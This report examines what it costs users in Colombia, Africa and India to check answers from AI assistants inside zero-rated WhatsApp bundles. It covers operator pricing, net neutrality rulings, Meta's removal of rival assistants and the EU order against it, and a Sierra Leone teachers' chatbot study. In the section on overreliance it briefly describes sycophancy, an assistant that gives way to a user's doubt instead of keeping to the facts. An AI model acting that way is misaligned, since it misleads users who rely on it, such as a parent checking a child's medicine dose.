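# AI assistants in free-data messaging apps, where checking an answer costs money

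## Free messaging data and the price of checking an answer

In much of Latin America, Africa and South Asia, people reach the internet mainly through messaging apps, above all WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta. This is in large part because of price. Mobile operators often let customers use certain apps without paying for data, or sell cheap packages that work only in those apps, while the rest of the web requires ordinary data, which costs more. The same apps now offer AI assistants, including Meta's own in WhatsApp and others run there by charities, governments and companies. A user can get a fluent answer from an assistant in seconds for almost nothing, and then have to pay for ordinary data to check it on the web.

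The checking cost of an answer is the money, time and effort a user spends to test it against another source. Even a person with home broadband spends time and attention on checking. A person whose phone has only messaging data also has to spend money, and in an inconvenient lump sum.

### What the operator charges at each step

Suppose a mother in Colombia has a prepaid phone whose only active package covers WhatsApp. Her child has a fever, and she asks an assistant in WhatsApp how much paracetamol to give. The package covers her question and the reply because both are WhatsApp messages. Under the reply is a link to a hospital's page with a dosing table. When she taps it, the phone opens the page on the open web, which the package doesn't cover. If she has credit on the phone, the operator may deduct the cost of loading the page at its rate for data outside a package. If she has no credit,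 the page won't load until she buys general data.

She can also test the answer within her messaging package at no extra cost. She can ask the assistant whether it is sure, or forward the answer to her sister or to a neighbour who once worked in a pharmacy. How useful these checks are depends on the assistant and on who is in her contacts.

Colombia's communications regulator, the CRC, collects prices from operators' websites every day. In June 2025, CRC (2025) counted 30 prepaid packages that worked only in named apps, and 21 of them included social media and messaging. Nine of the seven-day packages for general data cost between COP 6,000 and COP 8,000 (roughly US$1.50 to US$2) for 2 to 6 gigabytes. Colombia's legal minimum wage that year was COP 1,423,500 a month, or about COP 47,000 a day, so one of these packages cost between an eighth and a sixth of a day's pay at that wage, and a larger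 share for the many informal workers who earn less.

At those prices, a megabyte costs between 1 and 4 pesos. Suppose the hospital's page uses 3 megabytes. That data is worth about 3 to 12 pesos, but no package in that band sells for less than COP 6,000, so her first check costs her the price of a package. Further checks cost almost nothing until the package expires after seven days and she has to buy another.

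Opening the same page can therefore cost one person several hundred times what it costs another. The mother pays the full COP 6,000 to read the dosing table only if she wouldn't otherwise have bought the package. If she would have bought the data anyway, to look for work or to help with homework, reading the table costs her almost nothing extra. Shorter packages can also lower the entry price, but Colombian operators have been offering fewer of them. CRC noted that Movistar had withdrawn three of its three-day packages and Tigo had withdrawn two.

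Colombian monthly contract plans with a data cap included at least 35 gigabytes, so opening the dosing table is effectively free for those customers. A few contract plans also included a subscription to Perplexity, an AI search assistant that links to its sources. App-only packages were available only on prepaid plans, so the customers with the least general data are the most likely to have to pay a lump sum to check an answer.

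Even among them, some can still use the web without general data, because Wi-Fi at home, at work or in a café removes the charge. But Wi-Fi is far from universal. CRC's *Borrador Agenda Regulatoria 2026-2027*, the regulator's draft work plan, lists 49.4 million mobile internet connections and 9.1 million fixed ones in Colombia in 2024.

### Zero-rating, app-only bundles and free portals

Operators make apps cheap to use in several ways, which differ in how they affect a user who wants to open a link. With zero-rating, the operator doesn't charge for the data that a chosen app or site uses. With an app-only bundle, the user pays a low price for a package that works only for named apps. In *Beyond ‘zero sum’*, a study of mobile offers in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and South Africa, Hoskins (2019) grouped the two together because in both the operator uses price to favour certain content, and called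 the paid version "Near-0 Rating". The two are similar, but the cost of checking an answer depends more on the details of the offer than on its name.

Hoskins found in mid-2017 that the most common arrangement in monthly contracts was unlimited use of a few apps with a capped allowance for everything else. Tigo's "Combo" plan in Colombia, for instance, gave six unlimited apps and between 800 megabytes and 6 gigabytes of general data. Under such a plan, the cost of checking an answer changes over the month. Early on, opening a page uses part of the allowance. Once the allowance is gone, if the free apps keep working, the user, like the mother, can still get answers from the assistant but can't open the links.

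Hoskins called the usual prepaid offer a "triple-lock bundle" because it limited time, volume and content. Movistar in Mexico, for example, sold a capped amount of data for WhatsApp, Facebook and Twitter, valid for 24 hours to a month.

Another kind of free access is a limited portal, such as the one Facebook (now Meta) launched as Internet.org in 2013 and renamed Free Basics in 2015. Through a partner operator, people who paid only for voice calls could open a set of pared-down services, including Facebook, without charge, but nothing outside that set. By 2017 the company offered it in 63 countries. Users of such a portal can compare its services with one another for free, but whether that lets them check an answer depends on which services the company has included.

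| What the user has | Asking an assistant in WhatsApp | Opening a link in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free WhatsApp, general data left | No charge | Uses part of the allowance |
| Free WhatsApp, allowance used up | No charge, if the offer outlasts the allowance | Needs credit or a new package |
| App-only bundle that includes WhatsApp | Covered until the bundle runs out | Needs credit or a new package |
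| Free portal | Works only if the portal includes the app | Free inside the portal, paid outside it |
| One price for all data | Ordinary rate per megabyte | Ordinary rate per megabyte |

Free data can also make checking cheaper. From 2011 to 2018, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, arranged with operators in poorer countries to let people read the encyclopedia without a data charge. Hoskins also gives the example of a Brazilian state app with health information. If the mother's operator had exempted a site like these, she might have been able to see the dosing table for free. Her problem is that she has to pay for data to check answers she got for free.

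### Overreliance, sycophancy and calibration

Overreliance means acting on a wrong AI answer when checking or ignoring it would have been better. Whether checking would have been better depends partly on its price. Spending COP 6,000 to confirm which of two bus routes is quicker is not worthwhile, so a user who trusts the assistant and loses ten minutes has acted reasonably. Checking a child's dose is worth that price. A high checking cost therefore has two effects that are easy to confuse. It leads some people to skip checks that were worth making, and it makes other checks not worth making, so some errors reach users who acted sensibly.

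Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. It matters for the mother because her cheapest second opinion comes from the same assistant that gave the first. If she asks "are you sure?" and the assistant tends to follow the user's lead, its second reply reflects the doubt in her question much more than the facts about paracetamol.

Calibration is the match between how confident an assistant says it is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated assistant gives answers with 90 per cent confidence, nine in ten are correct. Someone who can open the hospital's page can make up for poor calibration by taking the time to check, but someone who would first have to pay COP 6,000 has little besides the assistant's tone to help them decide whether the answer is worth checking.

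### Where the law allows free app data

Some countries allow operators by law to price WhatsApp and the open web differently, and others forbid it. The disagreement is about net neutrality, the principle that operators should carry all data without favouring some of it by origin or type.

India has the plainest rule, set out in the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016), dated 8 February 2016. According to the regulator's summary (TRAI, 2016), no provider may "offer or charge discriminatory tariffs for data service on the basis of content", or achieve the same result through a contract with someone else. Providers may still offer cheaper access to emergency services, or cheaper data during public emergencies. Business Standard's *Trai bars differential tariff for data access* (2016) reported a penalty of 50,000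 rupees for each day of breach, up to a maximum of 5 million rupees.

The rule ended Free Basics in India; Mandhani (2016), in *TRAI favors Net Neutrality, releases regulations against discriminatory tariffs*, called it a big blow to the platform the morning after. It also rules out a WhatsApp-only bundle, since the price of that bundle depends on content too. The free-data premise has therefore not held in India since early 2016, and an Indian user pays the same rate per megabyte for chat as for a hospital's website. A web page still uses more data than a short text answer, and reading it takes time and a fair command of its language.

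In Colombia, the price gap between free apps and the rest of the internet persisted after a court ruled against it. A 2011 law forbade operators to discriminate between content but let them design offers for different market segments, which it said would not count as discrimination. Zero-rating relied on this exception, which the Constitutional Court struck down in May 2025 in ruling C-206/25. According to Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado 24* (2025), the majority held that such offers break the duty to treat traffic equally, use price to steer people towards apps the operator has chosen, and concentrate the market in a few large platforms.

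Some parties to the case argued that free messaging does no harm to the variety of information people get, because users can send each other any content they like. The Corte Constitucional rejected this argument because people can exchange content only with others on the same app, and cannot compare what they receive there with other sources without using data from their plan. It added that users of free social networks also have a disincentive to verify what they see. The court was discussing messages and posts in general, but its reasoning also applies to an AI assistant's answer, which arrives on the phone as another message.

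The Court delayed the ban for a year from the day it published the full text of its ruling, to give the market, the regulator and Congress time to adapt. The full text had still not appeared when the CRC put its draft work plan out for comment in the autumn of 2025, so the regulator set no dates for new rules. The ban therefore could not bind any operator until the autumn of 2026, or later if publication was delayed further. Colombian operators could lawfully sell free WhatsApp through most of 2026, but the regulator's count of what they actually sold dates from June 2025.

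It is also unclear how much the ruling will change for the mother with the feverish child. According to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, Ana Bejarano, one of the lawyers who brought the case, believes operators may still offer apps that don't use up a customer's data, provided customers choose which ones. She wanted wider access and said that having Instagram is not the same as being connected. But a person who can choose one free app will very likely choose WhatsApp, and would then still read the answer for free and pay to open the link. Some of the alternatives the Court listed would help the mother more, such as a limited amount of free data for any kind of traffic, or bonus data for open browsing. Even 50 free megabytes of that kind would let her open the dosing table and a dozen similar pages.

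Brazil and South Africa have taken neither path. Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, requires operators to treat data packets equally. Yet in mid-2017, when Hoskins checked the websites of every operator with more than a tenth of the market, 76 per cent of prepaid offers and 33 per cent of contract offers in Brazil included some form of free or specially priced app data. South Africa had no net neutrality statute at the time, but only 33 per cent of prepaid and 10 per cent of contract plans included such data, and none of those prepaid offers was a time-limited app bundle. Free Basics was available in South Africa but not in Brazil. The two cases show that a country's law can be a poor guide to what its operators offer. The figures are nine years old and offers change within months, so they are only a starting point for describing these markets.

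### A first step online or a closed substitute for the web

Supporters of zero-rating argue that it widens internet access. They say that data is expensive, a free app is better than none, and people who begin with WhatsApp or Facebook will go on to the rest of the web. The three judges who dissented in Colombia argued that offers for different budgets bring poorer people online, that nobody has to accept one, and that variety of information depends on the content a person can reach, not on the number of platforms that carry it. They said the majority had ended up harming the people who rely most on these platforms. In June 2025, CRC (2025) acknowledged a letter from one such citizen, who complained that the Court had hurt the poorest Colombians. The letter asked the authorities to keep WhatsApp, TikTok and Instagram free, and also asked for more free internet.

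Opponents reply that making a few apps free confines people to them. They argue that people drift towards whatever costs nothing, that the free apps nearly always belong to the largest companies, and that smaller services never get a chance to attract users. The digital rights group epicenter.works adds that if an operator can afford to give a customer a certain amount of WhatsApp data, it can afford to give the same customer the same amount of data for anything. This is hard to fault as a claim about network capacity, so long as the amount is fixed. It would not apply to "unlimited" WhatsApp, since text messages use little data and open browsing can use a great deal. It is weaker as a claim about business, because operators may earn something from favouring a popular app that they would not earn from open data, and their deals with platforms are too opaque for outsiders to tell whether they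 do.

Both camps have figures on whether zero-rated services are a "first step" to the full internet. Facebook claimed in 2015 that half of Free Basics users went on to pay for full mobile internet. The Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that campaigns for cheaper access, surveyed 1,000 users in each of eight countries, including Peru, Ghana and Bangladesh, and found that only 12 per cent had never been online before they used a zero-rated service. Hoskins, who reports both numbers, adds that research for the Mozilla Foundation in seven countries also counted against the "first step" idea. The independent surveys are stronger evidence than a company's account of its own product. But both figures could be true, because someone who had already been online, perhaps on a friend's phone, could still move from Free Basics to a paid plan and be counted in Facebook's half. Having been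 online before also doesn't show that a person can afford internet access now.

Whether a user has general data when an AI answer arrives matters more than either figure. The same body of research suggests that many do. Some people used free apps to stretch a capped allowance, saving their paid megabytes for other things, and they can check an answer for a modest price. For others, the free app was the only internet they had. The free-data premise describes both groups, but it limits the second much more, and not every WhatsApp user in Bogotá or Lagos is confined to the app.

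The Colombian judges disagreed less about these facts than about who had to prove them. Several parties had warned that a ban would slow the spread of internet access and raise prices for the poor. The Corte Constitucional found no conclusive evidence of that. It noted that zero-rated plans are not always the cheapest, that they sometimes push up the price of ordinary data, and that operators in countries with bans had responded with lower prices or free data for open use. Because it saw a fundamental right at stake, the Court applied its strictest test, under which doubt counted against zero-rating. The dissenters would have left economic regulation largely to Congress and had the regulator review abusive offers case by case. Under that approach, the same doubt would have led the Court to uphold the law. A legal commentary published by Chambers faulted the majority for treating net neutrality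 as an absolute value. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the Court's own summary, where it calls the principle non-absolute and lists exceptions it had accepted before, including priority for health and education sites during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The operators' trade association was still arguing in May 2026, in a Spanish-language report, that net neutrality rules have fallen behind the internet they govern and have brought no clear benefits (GSMA, 2026). Its members have an obvious stake in that conclusion. The majority in Bogotá went beyond disputing the evidence and rejected outright the idea that a partial internet for the poor is better than none. That position is harder to accept for somebody with a sick child at night and no general data, because the free assistant may be wrong but may also be the only source of advice available.

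## Meta AI in WhatsApp and the removal of rival assistants

For a while, people could choose between several free general-purpose assistants in WhatsApp, meaning chatbots that take questions on any subject. Besides Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, they could ask ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot or a Spanish assistant called Luzia. On 15 January 2026 Meta closed WhatsApp to its rivals, with exceptions for Italy and Brazil. People with general data could still use ChatGPT in its own app or a browser, but that option wasn't open to people with only an app-only bundle, who lost a way to get a second answer without buying more data.

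### Meta AI's spread through Africa, India and Latin America

Meta first released its assistant outside the United States in April 2024. The Kenyan technology site Techweez (2024) listed Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe among the first countries to get it, but Kenya was not included. The assistant worked only in English and ran on two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's language model at the time. It reached India in June, also in English. In July Meta added Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, among other languages, and opened the assistant in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru. That brought the total to 22 countries worldwide, according to LatinAmerican Post's *Meta AI Expands to 22 Latin American Countries* (2024), whose headline wrongly places them all in Latin America. Brazil followed in October.

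When Meta AI reached Kenya, it ran on Llama 3.2 and handled several languages, according to Tech-ish, another Kenyan site. Users could tap a blue circle to open a chat with it, or type "@Meta AI" in a group, and have it search the web or draw a picture without leaving WhatsApp. Tech-ish wrote that having no charge for the assistant was a significant benefit in a country where cost drives which technology people adopt. It also reported that early users found Meta AI weaker than ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity at harder reasoning. Meta has released newer models since, so that comparison is out of date. It is unconfirmed which model WhatsApp now uses in Nairobi or Bogotá.

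Public First's *Meta & SSA* (2026), a report on Meta's role in Sub-Saharan Africa, acknowledges that most AI models do not support African languages. It credits Meta's translation system, No Language Left Behind, with covering 48 of them. But translating a sentence into Hausa does not necessarily mean an assistant can discuss a sick child in that language.

New features also reach some markets late or skip WhatsApp. When Meta announced AI image generation for WhatsApp and Instagram in July 2026, it gave no launch date for South Africa (Gatemand, 2026, *Meta puts AI image studio into social feeds*). In August it expanded its AI tools for small businesses, which connect to Facebook and Instagram accounts, advertising campaigns and Google Workspace. The tools left out WhatsApp, which carries 93 per cent of the company's African AI prompts (Whitehead, 2026, *Meta's New AI Business Tools Skip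 WhatsApp*).

Ninety-three per cent of prompts to Meta AI in Sub-Saharan Africa come through WhatsApp, according to research that Meta paid for. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) gave the figure while covering a study of Nigeria by Public First, a research firm, and the Nigerian newspaper Leadership also reported it. According to ITWeb, a South African technology outlet, Meta commissioned the firm's companion study of South Africa, which belongs to the same regional project. Public First's *Methodology Note for Sub-Saharan Africa* describes its surveys and economic models at length but does not explain where the 93 per cent comes from. A survey can't count prompts, so the figure presumably comes from Meta's own usage records.

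The figure is believable, since Meta put the assistant inside an app that people already open all day. But it covers only prompts to Meta AI, so it doesn't show how many Africans use the assistant, how many of those users lack general data, or how much Africans use other companies' assistants. Public First's surveys can't show how many users lack general data either, because the company questioned people online through commercial panels, and someone whose phone has only WhatsApp data would struggle to open the questionnaire.

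WhatsApp users in many countries now see Meta AI whether or not they want it. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that people cannot turn the assistant off once it appears in Meta's apps, and that the bar for searching old WhatsApp messages also takes questions for it. Meta warns on its website that the assistant's messages may be inaccurate or inappropriate. Because this warning is the same for good and bad answers, it doesn't help the mother in Colombia decide whether to spend COP 6,000 checking the answer about paracetamol.

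### What a messaging bundle covers

Operators' terms probably count a chat with Meta AI as WhatsApp traffic under free or bundled plans, though this is unconfirmed. The question and answer travel between the WhatsApp app and Meta's servers, much like other messages, and an operator would need some effort to tell them apart. But some operators have excluded voice and video calls from their WhatsApp offers, and one could try to exclude the assistant too. On a capped bundle, a few generated images can use up data that would have covered many questions answered in text.

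The assistant can also draw on web pages that its user can't afford to open. When Meta AI launched in Africa, Techpoint Africa reported that it uses live search results from Google and Microsoft's Bing. Meta's computers do the searching and send only the finished answer to the phone, so a person with no general data can still get an answer based on current web pages.

It is unconfirmed how regularly Meta AI names or links to its sources in WhatsApp. However they are presented, the mother's package lets her read what is in the message itself but not the page behind a link. The message could include the name of a hospital, a sentence quoted from its page or perhaps a preview with the page's title.

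Even the source's name is of some use, because she may know the hospital and trust it, or notice that the answer comes from a shop that sells vitamins. She could also ask for the exact line from the dosing table, but she would still get only the assistant's account of the page. If the assistant had misread the table, or had put the hospital's name next to a dose from somewhere else, the message would look the same to her.

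### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rivals

Meta builds its own assistant into WhatsApp. Other companies have to run their chatbots through the WhatsApp Business API, a paid interface, and Meta sets the terms. Until October 2025 those terms did not restrict general-purpose assistants, and ChatGPT appeared in users' chat lists alongside businesses such as banks and airlines.

Meta changed the terms on 15 October 2025. The new policy banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The assistants already there, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Luzia, had until 15 January 2026 to leave. OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 50 million users on WhatsApp. That figure doesn't show how many of them depended on a WhatsApp bundle and how many had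 ChatGPT's own app on the same phone, so it is unknown how many had no affordable way to keep using ChatGPT after it left WhatsApp.

Chatbots with a narrower purpose could stay, such as one that a travel agency uses to answer its customers. Foondamate, a South African study assistant that pupils use on WhatsApp and Messenger, has helped more than 3 million students, and Public First still described it as a live service in a May 2026 report. It helps with homework but not with urgent health questions. In the same report, Public First praised free access to Meta's platforms, along with its open models and an undersea cable, as "permanent additions to Africa's digital infrastructure, not services that can be withdrawn", although Meta had withdrawn WhatsApp access from companies that competed with its own assistant four months earlier.

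Rivals kept their access in Italy and Brazil because competition authorities there intervened before the deadline. The Italian authority, the AGCM, was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, which it saw as a possible abuse of a dominant position. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a competition-law blog post by escadas, describes how the authority widened the case after Meta changed its terms, then imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also intervened, and Meta exempted users there from the January cut-off.

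### The message fee and the European order

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own investigation in December 2025. GDN Online reported that the companies that had complained included the developer of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it was considering an order to keep WhatsApp open to rivals during the investigation. On 4 March Meta let them back in but charged a fee for each message.

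A fee per message would cost an assistant's maker far more per user than it would cost a bank. If the fee were 5 US cents, a bank that sends a customer four messages a month would pay 20 cents. The maker of an assistant that answers ten questions a day for one user would pay about $15 a month, on top of what it costs to produce the answers, and many users pay nothing. The maker would have to charge them, limit their questions or leave WhatsApp. Many people who buy data by the day could not afford a monthly subscription.

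The Commission decided that the fee worked in practice like the earlier ban. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. Breaking the order could bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover, plus daily penalties. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of the EU's competition policy, said the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest, and that the Commission had last used interim measures in 2019.

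The European Commission can issue an interim order before proving that a company broke the law, if it finds that the company did so "at first sight" and that waiting for a final ruling risks serious and irreparable harm. It found that WhatsApp had dominated consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area (the EU and three of its neighbours) since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had refused rivals access to infrastructure that it had built for outside companies and previously opened to them. The Commission considered the case urgent because the market for assistants is growing fast. Ribera argued that the market might tip towards one company before the investigation ended, and that smaller assistants might have left by then.

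### Meta's defence

Meta said it would appeal. In a statement quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), Meta complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay".

This account and the Commission's statement that access had been free both have a basis, though they seem to conflict. WhatsApp charges businesses for many of the messages they start, such as marketing offers. Under the earlier terms, replies to customers who had written first were free. Because an assistant mostly replies, its provider could send a huge number of messages and pay Meta almost nothing. Meta therefore has a fair point that the old price list was not designed for chatbots of this kind.

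That would justify charging assistants for the load they put on WhatsApp, but not banning them, which Meta did first, or charging a fee far above Meta's costs. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but, as Chan noted, she gave no further details. Without figures for the fee and the cost of carrying the messages, outsiders can't tell how far above cost it was. The order of events counts against Meta, which offered paid access only after the Commission had threatened to act.

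The Commission later published its full decision, which MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises. It rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need access to WhatsApp, that technical pressure on Meta's systems justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored their meaningful access. The European Commission's February notice, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), states that an interim order does not prejudge the final findings in the case.

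It is also unconfirmed whether users in Europe have regained access to other assistants. After the five-day deadline had passed, the law firm Steptoe wrote that there was still no public confirmation that Meta had restored access.

### The price of losing ChatGPT outside Europe

Meta's argument that assistants don't need WhatsApp is most plausible in rich countries, though the Commission rejected it even there. A person in Lyon with a large data allowance can install ChatGPT's app and use it about as easily as they used ChatGPT in WhatsApp. The argument is much weaker for the mother in Colombia, because her package doesn't cover ChatGPT's app. She would have to buy general data to use it, and with that data she could open the hospital's dosing table instead.

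The removal of rival assistants from WhatsApp is a smaller loss in India, where the law prohibits WhatsApp-only bundles. Someone who used ChatGPT in WhatsApp has to download another app and have enough storage for it, but doesn't need a different kind of data package.

The exemption in Brazil may have protected many people for whom the difference matters, since most of the prepaid offers that Hoskins found there in 2017 favoured certain apps. The status of CADE's case at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed. *PL das big techs* (Magalhães, 2026) reported on 4 December that Brazil's lower house had passed PL 4675/2025, a bill on the economic conduct of large technology companies. The bill still needs the Senate's approval, and its effect on WhatsApp's terms is unclear.

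The European order covers users in Europe and does not require Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rivals in Lagos or Karachi. It is unconfirmed whether any competition authority in Africa or South Asia has taken similar action, or whether Meta has offered to let rivals return to WhatsApp there for a fee. The strongest known protection for rival assistants therefore applies in a region where most people could reach them in other ways.

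### What a second assistant was worth

When Meta removed rival assistants from WhatsApp, people on messaging bundles lost a cheap way to check an answer, on any subject and at any hour, with an assistant built by another company. They can still ask Meta AI again or forward its answer to a friend at the same cost as before. How useful a rival assistant is as a check depends on how often two assistants make the same mistake.

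Suppose, for illustration, that Meta AI and ChatGPT each get 10 out of every 100 health questions wrong, and the mother asks both assistants each question and compares the answers. If their errors are unrelated, ChatGPT will also be wrong on only 1 of the 10 questions that Meta AI gets wrong. If the errors have common causes, ChatGPT will get more of those 10 wrong. The table assumes the worst case, in which both assistants give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, so she sees no disagreement.

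| Meta AI's 10 errors that ChatGPT repeats | Questions on which the two disagree | Meta AI errors that disagreement reveals | Wrong answers among those that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrelated errors) | 18 | 9 | 1 in 82 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 in 90 |
| 10 (identical errors) | 0 | 0 | 10 in 100 |

If each assistant is wrong at a rate *e*, and the second repeats a share *s* of the first one's errors, disagreement reveals errors at a rate of *e*(1 − *s*). The error rate among answers that agree is *es* / (1 − 2*e*(1 − *s*)).

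A check is most likely to be worth paying for when the two assistants disagree, although the mother can't tell from the disagreement which one is right, and in half of these cases it is Meta AI. Suppose she asks the 100 questions far enough apart that she needs a new COP 6,000 package for each check. Checking every answer would cost her COP 600,000. If the assistants' errors are unrelated, checking only the disagreements would cost COP 108,000 and catch nine of Meta AI's ten errors. If ChatGPT repeats half of those errors, she would spend COP 60,000 and catch five. If it repeats them all, she would catch none.

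Different assistants' errors are unlikely to be completely unrelated, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Meta AI also searches with Bing, which is owned by Microsoft, the maker of Copilot, so one bad page near the top of the results could mislead both assistants. Foondamate runs on Llama, as Meta AI did in its first years, so a pupil who used one to check the other may have been asking closely related models.

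Both assistants can also make the same error because the question leaves out a detail. Pharmacies sell children's paracetamol syrup in different strengths. If the mother doesn't say which strength she has, both assistants may assume one that is common in the United States and recommend the same number of millilitres, which could be wrong for her bottle. A second assistant is most useful for catching arithmetic mistakes and invented figures, which the two are less likely to share.

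Two matching answers can also make people too confident. In the middle row of the table, agreement lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 10 per cent to just under 6. But a worried parent may take two matching answers as proof and skip a better check, such as asking the neighbour who used to work in a pharmacy.

It is also unclear how many people ever compared assistants in this way. Some who preferred ChatGPT may have used it instead of Meta AI. For them, the ban meant switching assistants, and the harm depends on which one was more accurate on the questions they asked, in the language they used. If Tech-ish's early users in Kenya were right that Meta AI was the weaker of the two, people like them may have lost more from switching than from losing a second opinion.

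## A teachers' chatbot in Sierra Leone: what an answer costs and what a web page costs

Checking an AI answer outside WhatsApp usually requires opening a web page. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,350 questions that teachers in Sierra Leone sent over 17 months to theTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot. It also compared the chatbot's answers with Google results for a sample of those questions. An average web page used 3,107 times as much data as an average chatbot answer.

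The first version of the paper covered 469 teachers and found AI 87 per cent cheaper than web search. In the December 2025 revision, Björkegren and colleagues count 529 teachers and put the saving at 98 per cent. The number of questions is the same. The first version excluded exactly 60 teachers who took the training but never sent a question afterwards, so they are probably the 60 added in the revision. Björkegren explained in OpenAI's *AI and the Next Development Leap* (2026), a recorded conversation from August, that the saving grew because AI became cheaper to run.

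### A contact in WhatsApp

Fab Inc., a London organisation, created theTeacher.AI, a chatbot that appears in WhatsApp as an ordinary contact. When a teacher types a question, the system sends the conversation to an OpenAI model with standing instructions to use sound teaching methods, write in short, simple English, and suggest ideas that suit a classroom with few resources. The chatbot answers only questions about education, so Meta's later ban on general-purpose assistants probably didn't apply to it.

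In 2020 only 8 per cent of Sierra Leone's secondary schools and 1 per cent of its primary schools had internet access, but 86 per cent of schools were within range of a mobile signal. An early workshop paper on the project, *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023), explained that the project chose WhatsApp because it used little data and teachers were familiar with it. The paper also calculated that OpenAI's $20 monthly ChatGPT Plus subscription would cost the equivalent of 52 per cent of the country's monthly GDP per head.

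The teachers worked in government schools or for EducAid, a non-profit school network. Each had between one and several hours of training, with practice questions and a brochure of possible uses. Among the 469 teachers in the first version, the median teacher sent about three questions a month, and the busiest tenth sent at least 21. Seventy per cent were active in their first month, but only about 25 per cent were by the seventeenth. These shares are slightly too high because they leave out teachers who never came back after training. However, 40 per cent of teachers in a survey said they had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to try the chatbot, and everyone sharing a phone would appear in the logs as one user.

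Even so, more teachers used the chatbot than searched the web. On average, 53 per cent used it on at least one day in 30, while only 25 per cent of those surveyed said they searched the web for help with teaching at least once a month. The comparison is rough because the chatbot figure comes from logs and the search figure from teachers' own reports. EducAid also ran the survey in its own schools, and some teachers may have wanted to please it. But 91 per cent said they used WhatsApp every day, so a lack of phones can't explain why so few searched.

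The teachers mostly asked for the kind of thing people usually look up. Requests for facts and explanations of concepts made up 69 per cent of the conversations, and lesson planning and assessment another 11 per cent. Asked in the survey why they used the chatbot instead of search, 85 per cent said it gave a useful answer right away, 72 per cent said it was more trustworthy, and 65 per cent said it worked better with their internet access.

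### The price of a page

The researchers calculated the size of each answer from its text. The average answer had 156 words and took up 0.80 kilobytes. To measure web pages, they set up a browser to imitate a Tecno Spark 8C, a common phone in the region, and gave it an internet address in Freetown, the capital. They loaded Google's top results for a random 1,000 of the questions and recorded everything each page downloaded. The average page was 2,499 kilobytes, because opening a page also downloads its pictures, advertisements, fonts and code.

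Mobile data in Sierra Leone cost about $1.01 per gigabyte (1,048,576 kilobytes), so a 2,499-kilobyte page cost $0.0024, about a quarter of a US cent. The last column of the table assumes a connection of 100 kilobits per second, which is realistic for an older 2G network.

| What the teacher loads | Data | Price of the data | Time on a slow connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI answer | 0.80 KB | $0.0000008 | Under a tenth of a second |
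| One web page | 2,499 KB | $0.0024 | Over 3 minutes |
| Three web pages | 7,497 KB | $0.0072 | 10 minutes |

Sierra Leone's GDP per head was $509 in 2021, or about $1.40 a day. Loading three web pages to check one answer costs about 0.5% of that daily figure. For the average American, who is 137 times richer by the same measure, the same share of income would be about a dollar per answer. The true cost is somewhat higher, because these figures exclude the data used to load Google's list of results.

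Still, a teacher who sent 21 questions a month and checked each answer against three web pages would spend only about 15 cents a month, which most people with a salary could afford. The price per megabyte is probably a smaller obstacle than the first data package, which a teacher has to buy whole, or the ten minutes three pages take to load on a weak signal.

The gap in data use between an answer and a web page also doesn't depend on free WhatsApp. The researchers priced both at the same ordinary data rate, so the gap would exist even under India's ban on app-only pricing.

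In the August conversation with OpenAI, Björkegren described an answer as a few kilobytes and gave a smaller ratio, over 700 to one, which would fit an answer of about 3.5 kilobytes. The paper's figure of 0.80 kilobytes may be lower because it counts only the characters in the text, while a real message also carries data for encryption and delivery. The price of a page is the same whichever figure is used.

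### Who pays for the answer

The 98 per cent saving is based on costs that different people pay. In the study, the cost of a web page is the price of the user's data. The cost of an AI answer also includes a computing fee, which the chatbot's operator pays to OpenAI and which depends on the length of the question, the standing instructions and the reply.

Almost all the cost of an answer is computing. Björkegren and colleagues put the total at $30.70 per thousand answers in early 2022, $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024. A saving of 98 per cent over loading a web page implies roughly 5 cents per thousand answers, if the price of a page hasn't changed. At that rate, the operator would pay nearly all of the roughly $2 cost of all 40,350 answers, while the teachers would pay $97 to load one page per question.

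Cheaper computing has therefore made it easier for a charity to offer answers, but it has not lowered the price of checking them, which depends on what operators charge for data and how large web pages are.

### What the pages contained

Loading a web page doesn't always help a teacher check an answer. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each of Google's top five results contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's answer. Forty-six per cent of the results did, and for 74 per cent of questions at least one of the five did. For roughly a quarter of questions, a teacher could open all five pages, using 12 megabytes of data at a cost of 1.2 cents, and find none that contained most of the answer's main ideas. That wouldn't show that the chatbot was wrong, since the pages might have been about something slightly different.

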